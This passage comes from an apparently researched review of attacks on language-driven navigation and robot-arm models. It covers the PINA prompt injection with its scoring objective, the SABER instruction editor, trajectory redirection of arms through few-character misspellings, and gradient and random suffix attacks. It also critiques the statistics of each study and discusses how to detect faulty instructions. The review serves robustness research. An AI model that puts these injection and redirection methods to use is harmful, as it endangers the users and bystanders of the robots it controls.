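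The black-box label overstates the difference between Vicuna and Llama, since Vicuna is a version of Llama with further training. The results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are better evidence of transfer between unrelated models, because the attacker could observe nothing about the target model and reused a suffix made for another model. GPT-4 completed 62% fewer routes under attack, although its completion rate fell by only 6.2 percentage points.

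Wen and colleagues also added the Llama suffix to instructions for LM-Nav, a robotic navigation system that uses GPT-3 to extract landmarks from the instruction, CLIP to match them to images, and a separate visual model to drive the robot. They used LM-Nav's original set-up of 20 routes in two environments, apparently ten in each. The success rate fell from 0.8 to 0.1 in the smaller environment and from 0.8 to 0.3 in the larger one. If there were ten routes in each, total successes fell from 16 to four. That drop is too large to attribute to chance, but one success in ten, as in the smaller environment, is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 45%.

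In LM-Nav, GPT-3 lists landmarks and never chooses a move, so there is no next-action probability for the suffix to lower. The suffix must have disrupted the list instead, perhaps by adding false landmarks or hiding real ones. It therefore did great damage in a way it was not optimised for, and may not have needed optimising at all.

### Would random text do the same?

Wen and colleagues tested three defensive prompts but no random suffix. The first version of their paper, from February 2024, also doesn't compare the suffixes with inserting or swapping words inside the instruction. The experiments therefore show that these suffixes are harmful, but they can't separate the effect of the loss function from that of putting strange text in the prompt.

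Much of the damage may come simply from the presence of strange text. VELMA-FT and VELMA-RBL learned from prompts in one fixed format, so any unexpected tokens might confuse them. On Map2Seq, the Llama and Vicuna suffixes did almost identical damage to VELMA-RBL, so matching the suffix more closely to the victim did not help there. In Lin and colleagues' word-swapping experiments, which did include a random control, random swaps caused most of the harm.

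However, VELMA-RBL completed about a third as many Touchdown routes with the Llama suffix as with the Vicuna suffix. The exact tokens clearly matter in that case, but two suffixes are too few to attribute the difference to the optimisation. Appending several random suffixes of the same length to VELMA-RBL's prompts would largely show how much of the damage comes from the optimisation. It would be most of the damage if task completion on Touchdown stayed near 20%, and little of it if completion fell to 6%.

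### PINA: optimising the outcome of the whole run

A prompt injection is text that an attacker slips into a language model's input so that the model acts on it as well as, or instead of, the user's request. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PINA*, use one to keep a navigator from its goal or send it along a worse route. (Jailbreaks of navigators seek compliance with harmful requests, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, classify them separately from attacks that cause trajectory errors.)

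PINA is a black-box attack, but its attacker has a simulator that resembles the target in structure, input and output formats, and general behaviour. The attacker can run whole episodes in this simulator and measure the results before using the finished prompt on the real target.

The main objective is a score built from the navigation metrics:

$$S = \sum_i w_i m_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The metrics mᵢ are path length, navigation error, success rate and measures of route quality such as SPL. The search keeps the prompt with the highest S, and an effective attack lowers success rate and SPL, so these two must have negative weights or be reversed before they are added. Liu and colleagues don't give the weights or explain how they combine metres with percentages. The attacker needs the true goal to compute S, but only while developing the prompt.

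S shows whether a prompt worked, but gives little idea of what to change. PINA therefore also feeds the original and attacked instructions to Llama 2 and compares the probabilities it assigns to tokens. One part of this comparison is the average KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The other looks for influential tokens by scoring each position t:

$$\text{Score}_t = |\Delta P_{\max}| + |\Delta H|$$

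ΔP_max is the change in the highest token probability. ΔH is the change in entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability. PINA averages the scores above a threshold and gives that average the same weight as the KL divergence.

The token score can miss a change in which token is most likely. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the attack changes these to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. A different token is now the most likely, but the highest probability and the entropy are the same, so the score is zero. The KL divergence is 0.63, so it does detect the change. Both measures ignore the true goal and describe how Llama 2 responds to the text, which may differ from how the navigator chooses its moves.

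The feedback generator turns these results into written suggestions, such as keeping influential words, replacing ineffective ones, adding distractions or reordering phrases. Another component rewrites the prompt accordingly, and PINA tests the new version. This repeats until S passes a threshold or PINA reaches the round limit. PINA uses Llama 2's probabilities to help suggest edits, but it chooses between prompts by S alone.

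### How much damage did PINA do?

Liu and colleagues developed the prompt on 100 R2R examples with NavGPT, an indoor navigator running on GPT-3.5. They tested it on that navigator, on NavGPT with GPT-4, and on a drone controlled by a language model. For comparison, they also tested four simpler injections: a plain competing instruction, one that uses escape characters, one that tells the model to ignore the earlier context, and a combination of such techniques.

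| Attack | GPT-3.5: SPL | GPT-3.5: ASR | GPT-4: SPL | GPT-4: ASR | Drone: SPL | Drone: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | – | 20.0% | – | 60% | – |
| Plain | 11.3% | 25.0% | 19.1% | 0% | 10% | 62.5% |
| Escape characters | 10.9% | 37.5% | 18.3% | 12.5% | 42% | 75.9% |
| Ignore context | 12.9% | 18.8% | 18.8% | 6.2% | 19% | 84.6% |
| Combined | 10.0% | 50.0% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 26% | 84.2% |
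| PINA | 3.6% | 75.0% | 5.6% | 75.0% | 1% | 100% |

PINA reduced SPL by about three-quarters on both indoor navigators and by almost everything on the drone. The GPT-4 and drone results also show that a prompt developed on one system can work on others. However, NavGPT's SPL was only 14% to 20% before the attack, so PINA had at most 20 points to remove. With GPT-3.5, navigation error rose by just 3%, from 8.49 to 8.76, because this navigator usually ended up far off course anyway. (Liu and colleagues define navigation error unusually, as the greatest distance between the navigator's path and the reference path.)

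The attack success rates are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues define ASR as the share of attacks that lead to mission failure, with a threshold of five standard deviations of SPL, but they don't explain what that deviation is calculated over. ASR can't be an ordinary failure rate, because with an SPL of 11.3%, the navigator almost certainly failed far more than 25% of its episodes under the plain attack. For the drone, any deviation from the correct path counted as a failure.

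Liu and colleagues also don't report the number of test episodes. All ten indoor rates are multiples of one-sixteenth, apart from rounding, which suggests that each test had 16 episodes. If so, PINA succeeded 12 times and the combined attack eight, a gap that chance could easily produce. The larger differences in SPL are somewhat better evidence that PINA is stronger, but they have no error bars either. In the drone tests, the smallest samples that would produce the four simpler attacks' rates are 8, 29, 13 and 19 episodes. Unless the real samples were much larger, Liu and colleagues tested the attacks on different numbers of episodes.

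PINA was also tested with parts removed. With only the navigation score, which gives feedback from whole runs, the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's SPL from 14.3% to 6.1%, about three-quarters of the complete method's effect. Adding only the KL divergence to that score made the attack weaker by this measure, with an SPL of 7.2%, while adding only the influential tokens gave 5.8%.

### Are newer language models any safer?

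The newest language model in either study is GPT-4, from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a test of either attack on a navigator that runs on a 2025 or 2026 model. GPT-4 resisted some attacks better than GPT-3.5 did, but not others. The plain injection's success rate fell from 25% on GPT-3.5 to zero on GPT-4, and the success rates of the two other basic injections fell by about two-thirds. But the combined attack and PINA worked just as often on GPT-4, and the Llama suffix reduced key-point accuracy more on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5.

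Research on web-browsing agents suggests that one prompt may not work everywhere. *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) reports high success on real sites, but this depended on tuning the attack to the model and on how much of the page's content the attacker controlled. PINA's prompt, tuned on NavGPT with GPT-3.5, also worked on the GPT-4 version and the drone without further tuning, but GPT-4 is much older than current language models.

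## What do instruction attacks on robot manipulation models add?

Several recent attacks target vision-language-action (VLA) models that control robot arms. Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove or opening a drawer. No published study seems to have tried these attacks on a navigator, and Puthumanaillam and colleagues warn that navigation may have different weaknesses. The attacks still matter for navigation because two of them have objectives that cover a whole rollout. SABER rewards an attacker for the difference between an attacked run and a normal one. Trajectory redirection steers the robot towards a different task, using actions generated by the victim model as targets.

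A VLA model reads the same instruction again with every new camera image. At the end of a run, the simulator checks whether the objects are where the task requires. LIBERO groups its tasks into four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and each task in Long takes several steps. LIBERO's instructions, such as the six-word "put the bowl on the stove", are much shorter than R2R's.

### SABER compares two rollouts

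*SABER* trains a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to edit instructions. This is a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees how each run turns out but has no gradients from the victim. The victim first performs the task with the normal instruction, and the software records whether it succeeded, how many steps it took and how many constraints it violated. The attacker then edits the instruction with up to four calls to its editing tools. It can alter characters, change whole words, or insert a clause such as an extra condition. The total limit is 200 character edits. Finally, the victim runs again with the edited instruction, and the attacker's reward is

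$$R = R_O - \lambda P$$

R_O measures the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. P, also between 0 and 1, penalizes visible editing and grows with the number of changed characters and tool calls. λ sets the weight of P.

The researchers trained a separate attacker for each of three kinds of harm. For task failure, R_O is 1 if the normal run succeeded and the attacked run failed, and 0 otherwise. For action inflation, R_O grows with the number of extra steps. For constraint violation, R_O grows with additional collisions, excessive force, abnormal movements and attempts to push joints past their limits.

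Suppose λ is 0.5 and an edit has a penalty P of 0.2. The edit gets a reward of 0.9 if it makes the task fail and −0.1 if it doesn't. SABER's training algorithm makes several attempts at the same scenario and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If none of the attempts causes a failure, their scores differ only because of their penalties, so training favours smaller edits over more harmful ones. This is probably why the attacker needed initial training on example edits from GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model. Without those examples, it lowered the success rate of one victim model, π0.5, by 8.7 percentage points instead of 16.7.

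Like DR-Attacker, SABER needs ground truth for its reward, since the simulator has to check whether the task succeeded. But SABER edits the instruction only once, before the run, which is easier in practice.

### What SABER achieved

The researchers trained SABER against π0.5 on 28 tasks, then tested it on 12 other tasks with π0.5 and five more VLA models. The table shows averages across the six models. The last two columns give the factor by which run length and the number of violations increased, each under the attacker trained to increase it.

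| Suite | Success, no attack | Success, attacked | Run length | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% | 86.7% | ×1.95 | ×1.06 |
| Object | 97.8% | 88.9% | ×1.44 | ×0.99 |
| Goal | 100% | 51.1% | ×2.56 | ×2.59 |
| Long | 82.2% | 66.7% | ×1.15 | ×1.39 |
| All | 93.9% | 73.3% | ×1.55 | ×1.33 |

Success fell by 20.6 percentage points overall, with falls ranging from 15.0 points for GR00T-N1.5 to 26.7 for π0. Each suite had only three test tasks, with five episodes per task and model, and the three Goal tasks account for nearly 60% of the overall fall. Choosing different test tasks could have changed the overall figure considerably.

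Goal may be the most vulnerable suite because its tasks share one scene, as *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) notes, so the image alone doesn't show which task to do. Spatial also uses a single scene, but all its tasks move a black bowl to a plate, so the instruction has less to specify. *Rephrase Before You Act* also cites results from LIBERO-Plus, a robustness benchmark built on LIBERO, in which altered instructions lowered the scores of ten VLA models by 14 to 50 points. Much of the apparent robustness came from models that ignored the instruction. SABER's average drop is near the bottom of that range, although the models and edits differ.

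The attacker trained to cause failure made fairly small edits, changing 13 characters on average. The one trained to lengthen runs changed 122, about five times the length of "put the bowl on the stove". Its results also overlap with task failure, because a robot that fails usually keeps moving until its time runs out, which adds steps and gives it more chances to hit something. Violations barely changed on Spatial and Object, and for one model, InternVLA-M1, the attack reduced them on Spatial from 476 to 130 per episode.

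As a baseline, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini the same editing tools without any further training:

| Attacker | Fall in success | Run length | Violations | Characters changed | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 14.5 points | ×1.37 | ×1.25 | 169 | 3.9 |
| SABER | 16.7 points | ×1.38 | ×1.27 | 76 | 3.1 |

SABER's harm figures in this comparison match its results on π0.5, the model it trained against. With 60 test episodes per model, an advantage of 2.2 points amounts to little more than one episode. The clearer gain is in the size of the edits, which SABER's reward penalises directly. The study doesn't compare SABER with random edits, so it doesn't show how much of the harm depends on guidance of any kind.

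### The victim as its own teacher

Trajectory redirection, published by Puthumanaillam and colleagues in June 2026, is a targeted attack. In their main example, the user asks the robot to put a bowl on the stove, and the attacker wants the bowl on the plate. Before the run, the attacker may submit one edited version of the instruction. It can differ from the original by at most 12 characters, and it must pass automatic checks that it still reads as the original command and doesn't mention the attacker's task.

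To search for such an instruction, the attacker needs to know which movements would put the bowl on the plate. Puthumanaillam and colleagues get this information from the victim model instead of human demonstrations. At each camera image, they query the frozen model with the original instruction, the attacker's explicit instruction and the candidate edit, which produce actions A_b, A_t and A_c, respectively. They use the explicit instruction only for the search, and the robot never receives it in the final attack.

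Let ℓ be the average squared difference between two sequences of actions, counting only the actions the robot would execute before its next query. The search measures how far the candidate's actions are from each of the other two, relative to the distance between those two:

$$d_t = \frac{\ell(A_c, A_t)}{\ell(A_b, A_t)}, \qquad d_b = \frac{\ell(A_c, A_b)}{\ell(A_b, A_t)}$$

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The margin loss is then

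$$\max\{0,\; d_t - d_b + \mu\}$$

where μ is 0.05. The loss reaches zero once the candidate's actions are closer to the attacker's task than to the user's by at least that margin.

In a hypothetical case with a single movement, the original instruction would leave the arm where it is, and the attacker's instruction would move it 10 cm to the right.

| Movement under the candidate | d_t | d_b | Margin loss | Margin loss plus half of d_t |
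|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 8 cm | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 20 cm | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.50 |

The margin loss correctly rejects the 4 cm movement, but it gives the same value to 8 cm and 20 cm, even though 20 cm overshoots the plate. The search therefore adds half of d_t, as in the last column. It also adds 0.02 for every changed character to favor smaller edits.

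Each round of the search generates up to 512 candidate instructions with misspellings, altered spacing and similar edits. It discards those that break the text rules, scores the rest on a stored set of images, and runs the robot with up to 16 of the best. It then adds images from up to four of these runs to the stored set, each with the victim's actions under the original instruction and under the attacker's, and the next round scores its candidates on the enlarged set. The search ends after a success or eight rounds. If an edit succeeds, a final stage removes its unnecessary changes.

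### Why scores on recorded images mislead

Scores on recorded images become unreliable once an edit changes the robot's path. For example, if the arm approaches the bowl from a slightly different angle, the next image may show the gripper in a position that appears in neither the normal run nor the run of the attacker's task.

A candidate can also have a good average score despite a single decisive error. It may match the attacker's task very closely while the robot places the bowl, but that match is useless if the robot failed to pick the bowl up.

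*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the mismatch in an attack on camera images. The paper's method updates its targets as the robot's path changes. In one scene, three other image perturbations reproduced the recorded target actions more closely than this method's perturbation did, but all three failed when the robot ran, while this method's succeeded.

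Puthumanaillam and colleagues provide broader evidence by removing parts of their search. They tested the versions on LIBERO-Goal with π0.5 as the victim:

| Search | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Random edits that satisfy the text rules | 11.7% |
| Scores on fixed images | 54.8% |
| Distance to the attacker's task only, with new images | 71.6% |
| Both distances, without new images | 79.3% |
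| Complete method | 95.1% |

The second and fourth versions both use the two distances and add no new images. The study doesn't explain how they differ, although one did 25 points better. Depending on which of them is the right comparison, adding images from attacked runs raised the success rate by 16 or 40 points. Comparing candidates with the original task as well as the attacker's added another 24. (The complete method's rate is also uncertain, because the study's breakdown by suite gives 97.9% for the same model and tasks.)

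Random edits were far less effective than guided ones against manipulation models, whereas random word swaps did almost as much damage as DR-Attacker to navigators. These results are compatible because a random edit is far more likely to cause some failure than to make a robot complete a specific different task. The choice of objective may therefore matter more in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones.

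### How to read the 90% success rates

The full experiments covered nine VLA models. The last column gives the study's reported median number of characters changed in successful attacks.

| Model | Success on the user's task | Success on the attacker's task when asked directly | Attack success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 3.7 |
| MolmoAct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 93.4% | 3.1 |
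| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 2.6 |
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 4.2 |
| SmolVLA | 88.8% | 85.4% | 94.7% | 3.3 |
| GR00T-N1 | 93.9% | 92.6% | 96.8% | 2.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 3.8 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 82.9% | 95.6% | 2.4 |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 5.4 |

An attack counts as a success only if the object ends up where the attacker wanted and the user's task fails. The success rate exceeds 90% for seven of the nine models, and the attacks change about 3.4 characters on average. Most attacks that caused a failure also met the attacker's goal. OpenVLA, for example, failed the user's task in 94.6% of cases and completed the attacker's in 93.2%.

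These rates cover only cases where the robot could complete both tasks when asked directly, which is sensible because a robot can't be redirected to a task it can't perform. But OpenVLA could complete the attacker's task in only 69.4% of cases, so its attack success rate corresponds to at most 64% of all the cases the researchers considered.

The simulated tests also favor the attacker. The search can restart the same episode many times with every object in the same position, and the final test uses that episode again. Where a model's actions involve chance, the final test is a single run with a fixed random seed. The 97.5% for π0.5 is therefore the share of episodes in which the search found an edit that worked under those exact conditions. It doesn't measure how often the same edit would work if someone moved an object slightly.

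The experiments on a real arm test this better. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained three of the models on 20 tabletop tasks and ran the search for instruction edits on the robot itself. They then ran each final instruction 15 times, shifting the movable objects by up to about 3 cm between runs. The models performed the tasks reliably with the original instructions, but their success rates fell sharply with the edited ones.

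The attacker needs no gradients or human action labels, but must be able to submit any instruction with any image and read the exact actions that come back. The attacker also uses the simulator's information about the scene to choose a feasible alternative task, and uses the simulator's final check to confirm that both conditions for success hold. On the real robot, people reset the table and judged the outcomes.

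The reported figure of 41.6 queries per successful attack on π0.5 looks too low. The robot executes five actions from each query before making the next. In SABER's tests, π0.5 took about 105 steps to finish a LIBERO-Goal task, which is about 21 queries. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say their count includes one run of the user's task and one of the attacker's. Those two runs alone would use about 42 queries, before the search had scored any candidates.

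The study also gives some evidence of how a few wrong characters can redirect an arm. In one example with π0.5, the edit misspells the destination, "stove". Puthumanaillam and colleagues replaced the model's internal activations for that word with those from the correctly spelled instruction, and the robot's first movements no longer resembled the attacker's task. Replacing the activations for ordinary words such as "put" had little effect. The misspelled destination was therefore the cause in that example, but this doesn't explain why it led the robot to the plate.

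### Attacks on single actions

Earlier attacks on VLA models used step-level objectives. *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models* (Jones, Robey and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to optimise suffixes that would make OpenVLA produce a chosen movement. According to Puthumanaillam and colleagues, one suffix could keep working for many steps as the camera images changed. But repeating one movement can't complete a task such as moving a bowl to a plate, which requires the arm to reach, grasp, lift, carry and release.

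*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on text, images and both together. The white-box text attack finds the word with the largest gradient and replaces it with the candidate that increases the loss most. The loss measures how far the model's action moves from the correct one, which is defined as the action the model normally chooses. The paper's general formula minimises this loss, but the individual steps maximise it, which fits the stated aim. One version searches freely, and four others each favour one kind of edit, such as replacing a noun with "it" or adding a negation.

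Yan and colleagues tested the attacks on a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO. They report only how often the robot failed under attack, so the first row of the table uses OpenVLA's normal failure rate from the redirection study for comparison. The averages over the four suites are recalculated from each suite's results.

| Change to the instruction | Failure rate, average | Failure rate, Long |
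|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| Free gradient search | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Vague words for objects | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| Changed or weakened attributes | 56.4% | 54.2% |
| Looser spatial terms and quantifiers | 42.6% | 50.0% |
| Negations and comparisons | 50.9% | 75.0% |
| Random code-like suffix | 82.3% | 83.3% |

Looser spatial terms made the robot fail half of the Long tasks, but it probably fails almost as many without an attack. The two studies may have used different versions of OpenVLA, so differences of a few points mean little.

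The random suffix needed neither gradients nor an objective, yet it caused slightly more failures than the free gradient search. The suffix attack on the street navigator VELMA had no random-text control, and VLA-Fool's result makes it more plausible that strange text caused much of the damage there. The random suffix is an imperfect control, because one published example also contains a command to ignore other text, and the gradient search replaced words inside the instruction instead of adding text at the end.

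### Could an attacker redirect a navigator in the same way?

Using the victim as a teacher would be simple with a navigator. An attacker who wants the navigator to enter the bedroom instead of the study could explicitly instruct it to go to the bedroom and record the viewpoint it chooses at each step. The attacker would then look for a small edit to the original instruction that leads to the same choices, rescoring the candidates at the viewpoints that the edited runs reach. The attacker would need neither the annotated path nor the original goal, and could confirm success because they know which room they chose. To apply Puthumanaillam and colleagues' full criterion, however, they would also need to know where the user wanted the navigator to go.

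Such an attack would work best on a navigator that follows instructions well, so recent navigators would be better teachers than EnvDrop. Instruction length is a bigger obstacle. "Put the bowl on the stove" names the destination in one word, so a misspelling can affect the robot's only clue to where the bowl goes. If a word in an R2R instruction is misspelled, the navigator still has several other clues to the route. The closest match to the LIBERO experiments would be a navigator on the dialogue task NDH that receives only the last answer. DR-Attacker did most of its damage on that task, but no one has tested whether an attacker could also choose where such a navigator ends up.

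## Is the agent wrong when the attack has changed the meaning?

One attack on a film-review classifier changed "film" to "films" in a sentence telling readers to skip the film, and the classifier then labelled the review positive. The classifier was wrong, because the extra letter did not make the review favourable. Attacks on navigators are harder to judge. If "stop by the table" becomes "stop by the stairs", the new sentence may describe a different route, and a navigator that stops by the stairs has done what it was told. Researchers still score the run against the original goal and count it as a failure, so some of the failures they attribute to attacks may be runs in which the navigator correctly followed the changed instruction.

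### Can context correct a wrong word?

Lin and colleagues anticipated this objection to DR-Attacker, which swaps one noun at each step. They concede that a swap changes the word's meaning, but still treat the result as an ordinary adversarial example because the attacker changes only one word at a time and uses the same kind of word, so the sentence stays grammatical. Their main argument is that a person who understands the whole instruction and looks around would notice the wrong word, such as "stairs" in place of "table", and still go the right way. They add that such errors occur in practice, for instance when an object is no longer where the instruction places it.

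The reply depends on the claim about people, and Lin and colleagues don't report testing it. One of their examples supports them. In a conversation from the dialogue dataset, the guide answers, "go to the right side door and that should be the goal room". DR-Attacker replaces "door" with "room". The room on the right lies behind the same door, so a navigator that goes elsewhere has made a mistake.

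Context doesn't always help a person guess the intended word. In the earlier example, "Walk down the hallway, go through the door and stop by the table", DR-Attacker's rules allow it to replace "table" with "door". The result, "go through the door and stop by the door", is a little clumsy but possible to follow. If the table is five metres into the room, a person who follows the edited instruction will stop too early and also fail. The reverse swap gives "go through the table", which nobody can do, and a person standing in front of a door would guess the intended word.

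The agent can therefore use context to correct a swap that makes the instruction impossible, or that replaces information also given elsewhere, but not one that produces another sensible instruction. Words that describe the stopping place are especially vulnerable, because nothing later in the instruction can reveal the error.

DR-Attacker can choose a different swap at each step, so a person who remembered the earlier versions of the instruction might see "table" in four of them and "door" in one, and could work out which was right. A single edit made before the run leaves no such clue, so it is easier to defend an agent that follows the altered instruction in that case.

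Testing attacked instructions on people would be straightforward. Taioli and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave machine-written instructions to people in the simulator and rated an instruction as high quality if two out of three people reached the goal. People reach the goal with about 86% of the original R2R instructions. With 240 runs each of the original and attacked instructions, a standard statistical test would detect a fall to 76% about four times in five. If people did nearly as well with the attacked instructions, Lin and colleagues would be right that the navigator is at fault. The dialogue task needs this test most, because the attack did serious damage there and a short answer offers little context.

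### What human judgements did to text attacks

Researchers who study text classifiers did ask people to judge the attacks, and people rated them poorly. Morris and colleagues divide the constraints on an edited text into four kinds: it should keep the original meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original wording, and not look altered. An attack need not satisfy all four. For example, someone sharing an illegally copied document may not care whether readers notice the changes.

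Earlier studies often asked people how similar two texts were. Morris and colleagues consider this too lenient, because two sentences that differ by a few words can seem similar even if they mean different things. When they asked people directly about meaning, GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70 out of 5, even lower than TextFooler's 3.28. In one of TextFooler's edits, a "riveting" and "romantic" ride became a "baffling" and "sappy" motorbike. The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, and a human reader might have changed theirs too.

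People shown a mixture of original sentences and TextFooler's versions could also tell which were which 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The stricter version of TextFooler used a grammar checker and required similarity scores of at least 0.9 for each pair of swapped words and 0.98 for the whole sentence. The table shows its results against BERT on each dataset. People rated only the first three datasets, which contain reviews. The last two test whether one sentence follows from another.

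| Dataset | Meaning score, before | Meaning score, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

They removed the constraints one at a time to find out which mattered most. Without the grammar checker, attack success rose by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Without the minimum similarity for whole sentences, it rose to between 23% and 45%, and without the minimum similarity for swapped words, to between 53% and 87%.

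This weakens one part of Lin and colleagues' reply. Replacing a noun with another noun keeps the instruction grammatical but does nothing to preserve its meaning, and the grammar requirement barely restricted the attacks on classifiers. Requiring the two words to be near-synonyms would reject most of DR-Attacker's swaps, since one instruction rarely uses two words for the same thing.

Such a rule would also be the wrong standard for navigation, because an edit has to preserve the route through a particular building, and comparing two texts can't establish that it does. If a chair stands next to the table, "stop by the chair" leads to the right place even though it names a different object. But if the hallway has two tables, replacing "the round table" with "the table" may send a careful reader to the wrong one, although the sentences are almost identical.

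### What should a navigator do with an honest mistake?

People give wrong directions even without an attacker. In Taioli and colleagues' opening example, the correct instruction is to leave the bathroom and go right, then turn left at a big clock and wait by the bed in the bedroom. The user says "left" instead of "right", so the navigator goes left and stops in the wrong place, even though it never passed a clock.

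The first turn is hard to criticise, because nothing yet suggested the instruction was wrong. The navigator's mistake comes later, when it carries on even though the clock hasn't appeared. A person would probably turn back. The usual success rate records only where the run ended, so it can't distinguish the excusable turn from the failure to notice the missing clock.

In a comparison of six navigation systems, up to three errors per instruction lowered success rates by as much as 25%. (Taioli and colleagues' formula for these drops is a plain difference between two success rates, but their text calls the results relative, so the absolute losses are uncertain.)

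They also tested whether a program could recognise a faulty instruction. Their detector, IEDL, is a transformer that compares the instruction with everything the navigator saw during a complete run. A simpler method uses the image-matching model CLIP to check whether each room and object in the instruction came into view. Each score below is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen faulty instruction as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

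| Errors in the instruction | CLIP check | IEDL |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| One object | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| One room | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| One object and one room | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| One of each | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The 0.94 is slightly inflated, because Taioli and colleagues chose the version of IEDL that scored best on those same instructions. The low score for directions is more informative. A reversed direction did more harm than a wrong object or room, yet even a detector built for the purpose could barely detect it from the whole run. A navigator that follows a reversed direction produces a run that matches the instruction, so only missing landmarks can reveal the error. If the wrong turn comes near the end, there may be no landmarks left to check. It therefore seems harsh to blame a navigator for every run that a reversed direction spoils.

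IEDL also found mistakes in the standard data. It flagged 25 of the 1,839 validation episodes in the continuous version of R2R, and Taioli and colleagues inspected them and found wrong annotations in eight. On a longer dataset, it flagged 118 of 3,669 episodes, of which ten contained an error. Some navigators have therefore lost points for following a faulty instruction that no attacker had changed. These error counts are minimums, since nobody inspected the episodes that IEDL didn't flag.

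A navigator that suspects a mistake in its instruction can ask the user about it instead of obeying or ignoring the doubtful word. *I2EDL* (2024) uses IEDL's pre-trained models to detect possible errors during the run, so that the user can correct them. The detector has to be accurate, because a navigator that asks too often burdens the user. Benchmarks with no user to answer can't reward this behaviour. A navigator that stops partway to query an impossible instruction has acted sensibly, but the run counts as a failure in its success rate.

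### When ignoring a word looks like robustness

A navigator that reaches the original goal despite a changed word may have detected the error, or it may never have used the word. A researcher who tests only one kind of edit can easily confuse the two. The table shows where three hypothetical navigators would end up.

| Navigator | Edit keeps the route | Edit describes another possible route | Edit makes no sense in the building |
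|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | Original goal | The new place | Original goal, or asks |
| Ignores the edited word | Original goal | Original goal | Original goal |
| Is easily confused | Wrong place | Unpredictable | Wrong place |

If an attacker makes only edits that change an instruction's meaning, and the researcher scores every run against the original goal, an agent that correctly follows the edited instruction gets the worst possible score, while one that ignores the edited word gets a perfect score.

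Masking experiments show that this is a practical problem. When Zhu and colleagues masked every object word in the instructions, VLN-Transformer, a street navigator tested on Touchdown, lost only 6% of its successes. HAMT, tested indoors on English instructions from RxR, lost 32%, partly because it had been using those words. VLN-Transformer completed only 16% of its routes even with the full instructions, while people complete 92%, and it lost 15% of its successes when the same number of random words were masked. Zhu and colleagues conclude that outdoor navigators understand object words poorly, so VLN-Transformer's smaller loss doesn't show that it is five times as robust as HAMT.

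An agent may also be unaffected by a changed instruction because it reads the rest of the text well. *Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* masked direction words during both training and testing. Its street navigator got worse but still completed many routes, whereas masking only during testing had removed up to 90% of successes in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. The street navigator had probably learned to infer the missing turns from the surrounding text. Lin and colleagues expect a person to recover in a similar way, but a mask makes this easier than a wrong word does, because it shows where information is missing.

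Being able to backtrack doesn't guarantee recovery either. FAST, an indoor navigator that can backtrack when it detects a mistake, lost 38% of its successes when Zhu and colleagues masked the object words in its instructions, about the same as EnvDrop's 36%. FAST had little to check its position against because the instructions no longer named any landmarks.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a test that replaces words instead of masking them, and their sample instruction shows how much the type of word matters. When random words replace the nouns, it begins "Go left down the portrait toward the sofa fountains". No building matches that, so a good navigator should fall back on the rest of the text, and one that still reaches the original goal has coped with nonsense. When the directions are changed, the instruction sends the navigator right down the hallway and through a door on the right.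 That route may well exist, so a navigator that still reaches the original goal may simply have disregarded the instruction.

One useful control removes the instruction altogether, and Hahn and colleagues included a version of this by masking all the language input. If a navigator does nearly as well without any text, its resistance to word changes is not evidence that it understands instructions. Another control uses two edited versions of each instruction, one that keeps the route and one that deliberately describes a different route and is scored against its own destination. A navigator that understands instructions should succeed on both versions.

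NavTrust includes a test that masks half of the unimportant words in an instruction. This is a fairer edit than DR-Attacker's swaps, because a careful reader should still reach the original goal. Success falls by 12% to 28% on this test, and it is unlikely that the agents fail because they are correctly following a different route.

### Four tests for an edited command

Puthumanaillam and colleagues, who redirected robot arms to tasks of their own choosing, counted an attack as successful only if the edited instruction preserved the user's command, as judged by four automatic tests. In their main example, the user wants a bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate.

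| Test | How the software checks it | What could still pass this test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Small change | At most 12 characters inserted, deleted or replaced | A reversed turn, since changing "left" to "right" takes four edits |
| Readable | At least two words, few symbols and no gibberish | A clear command for another task |
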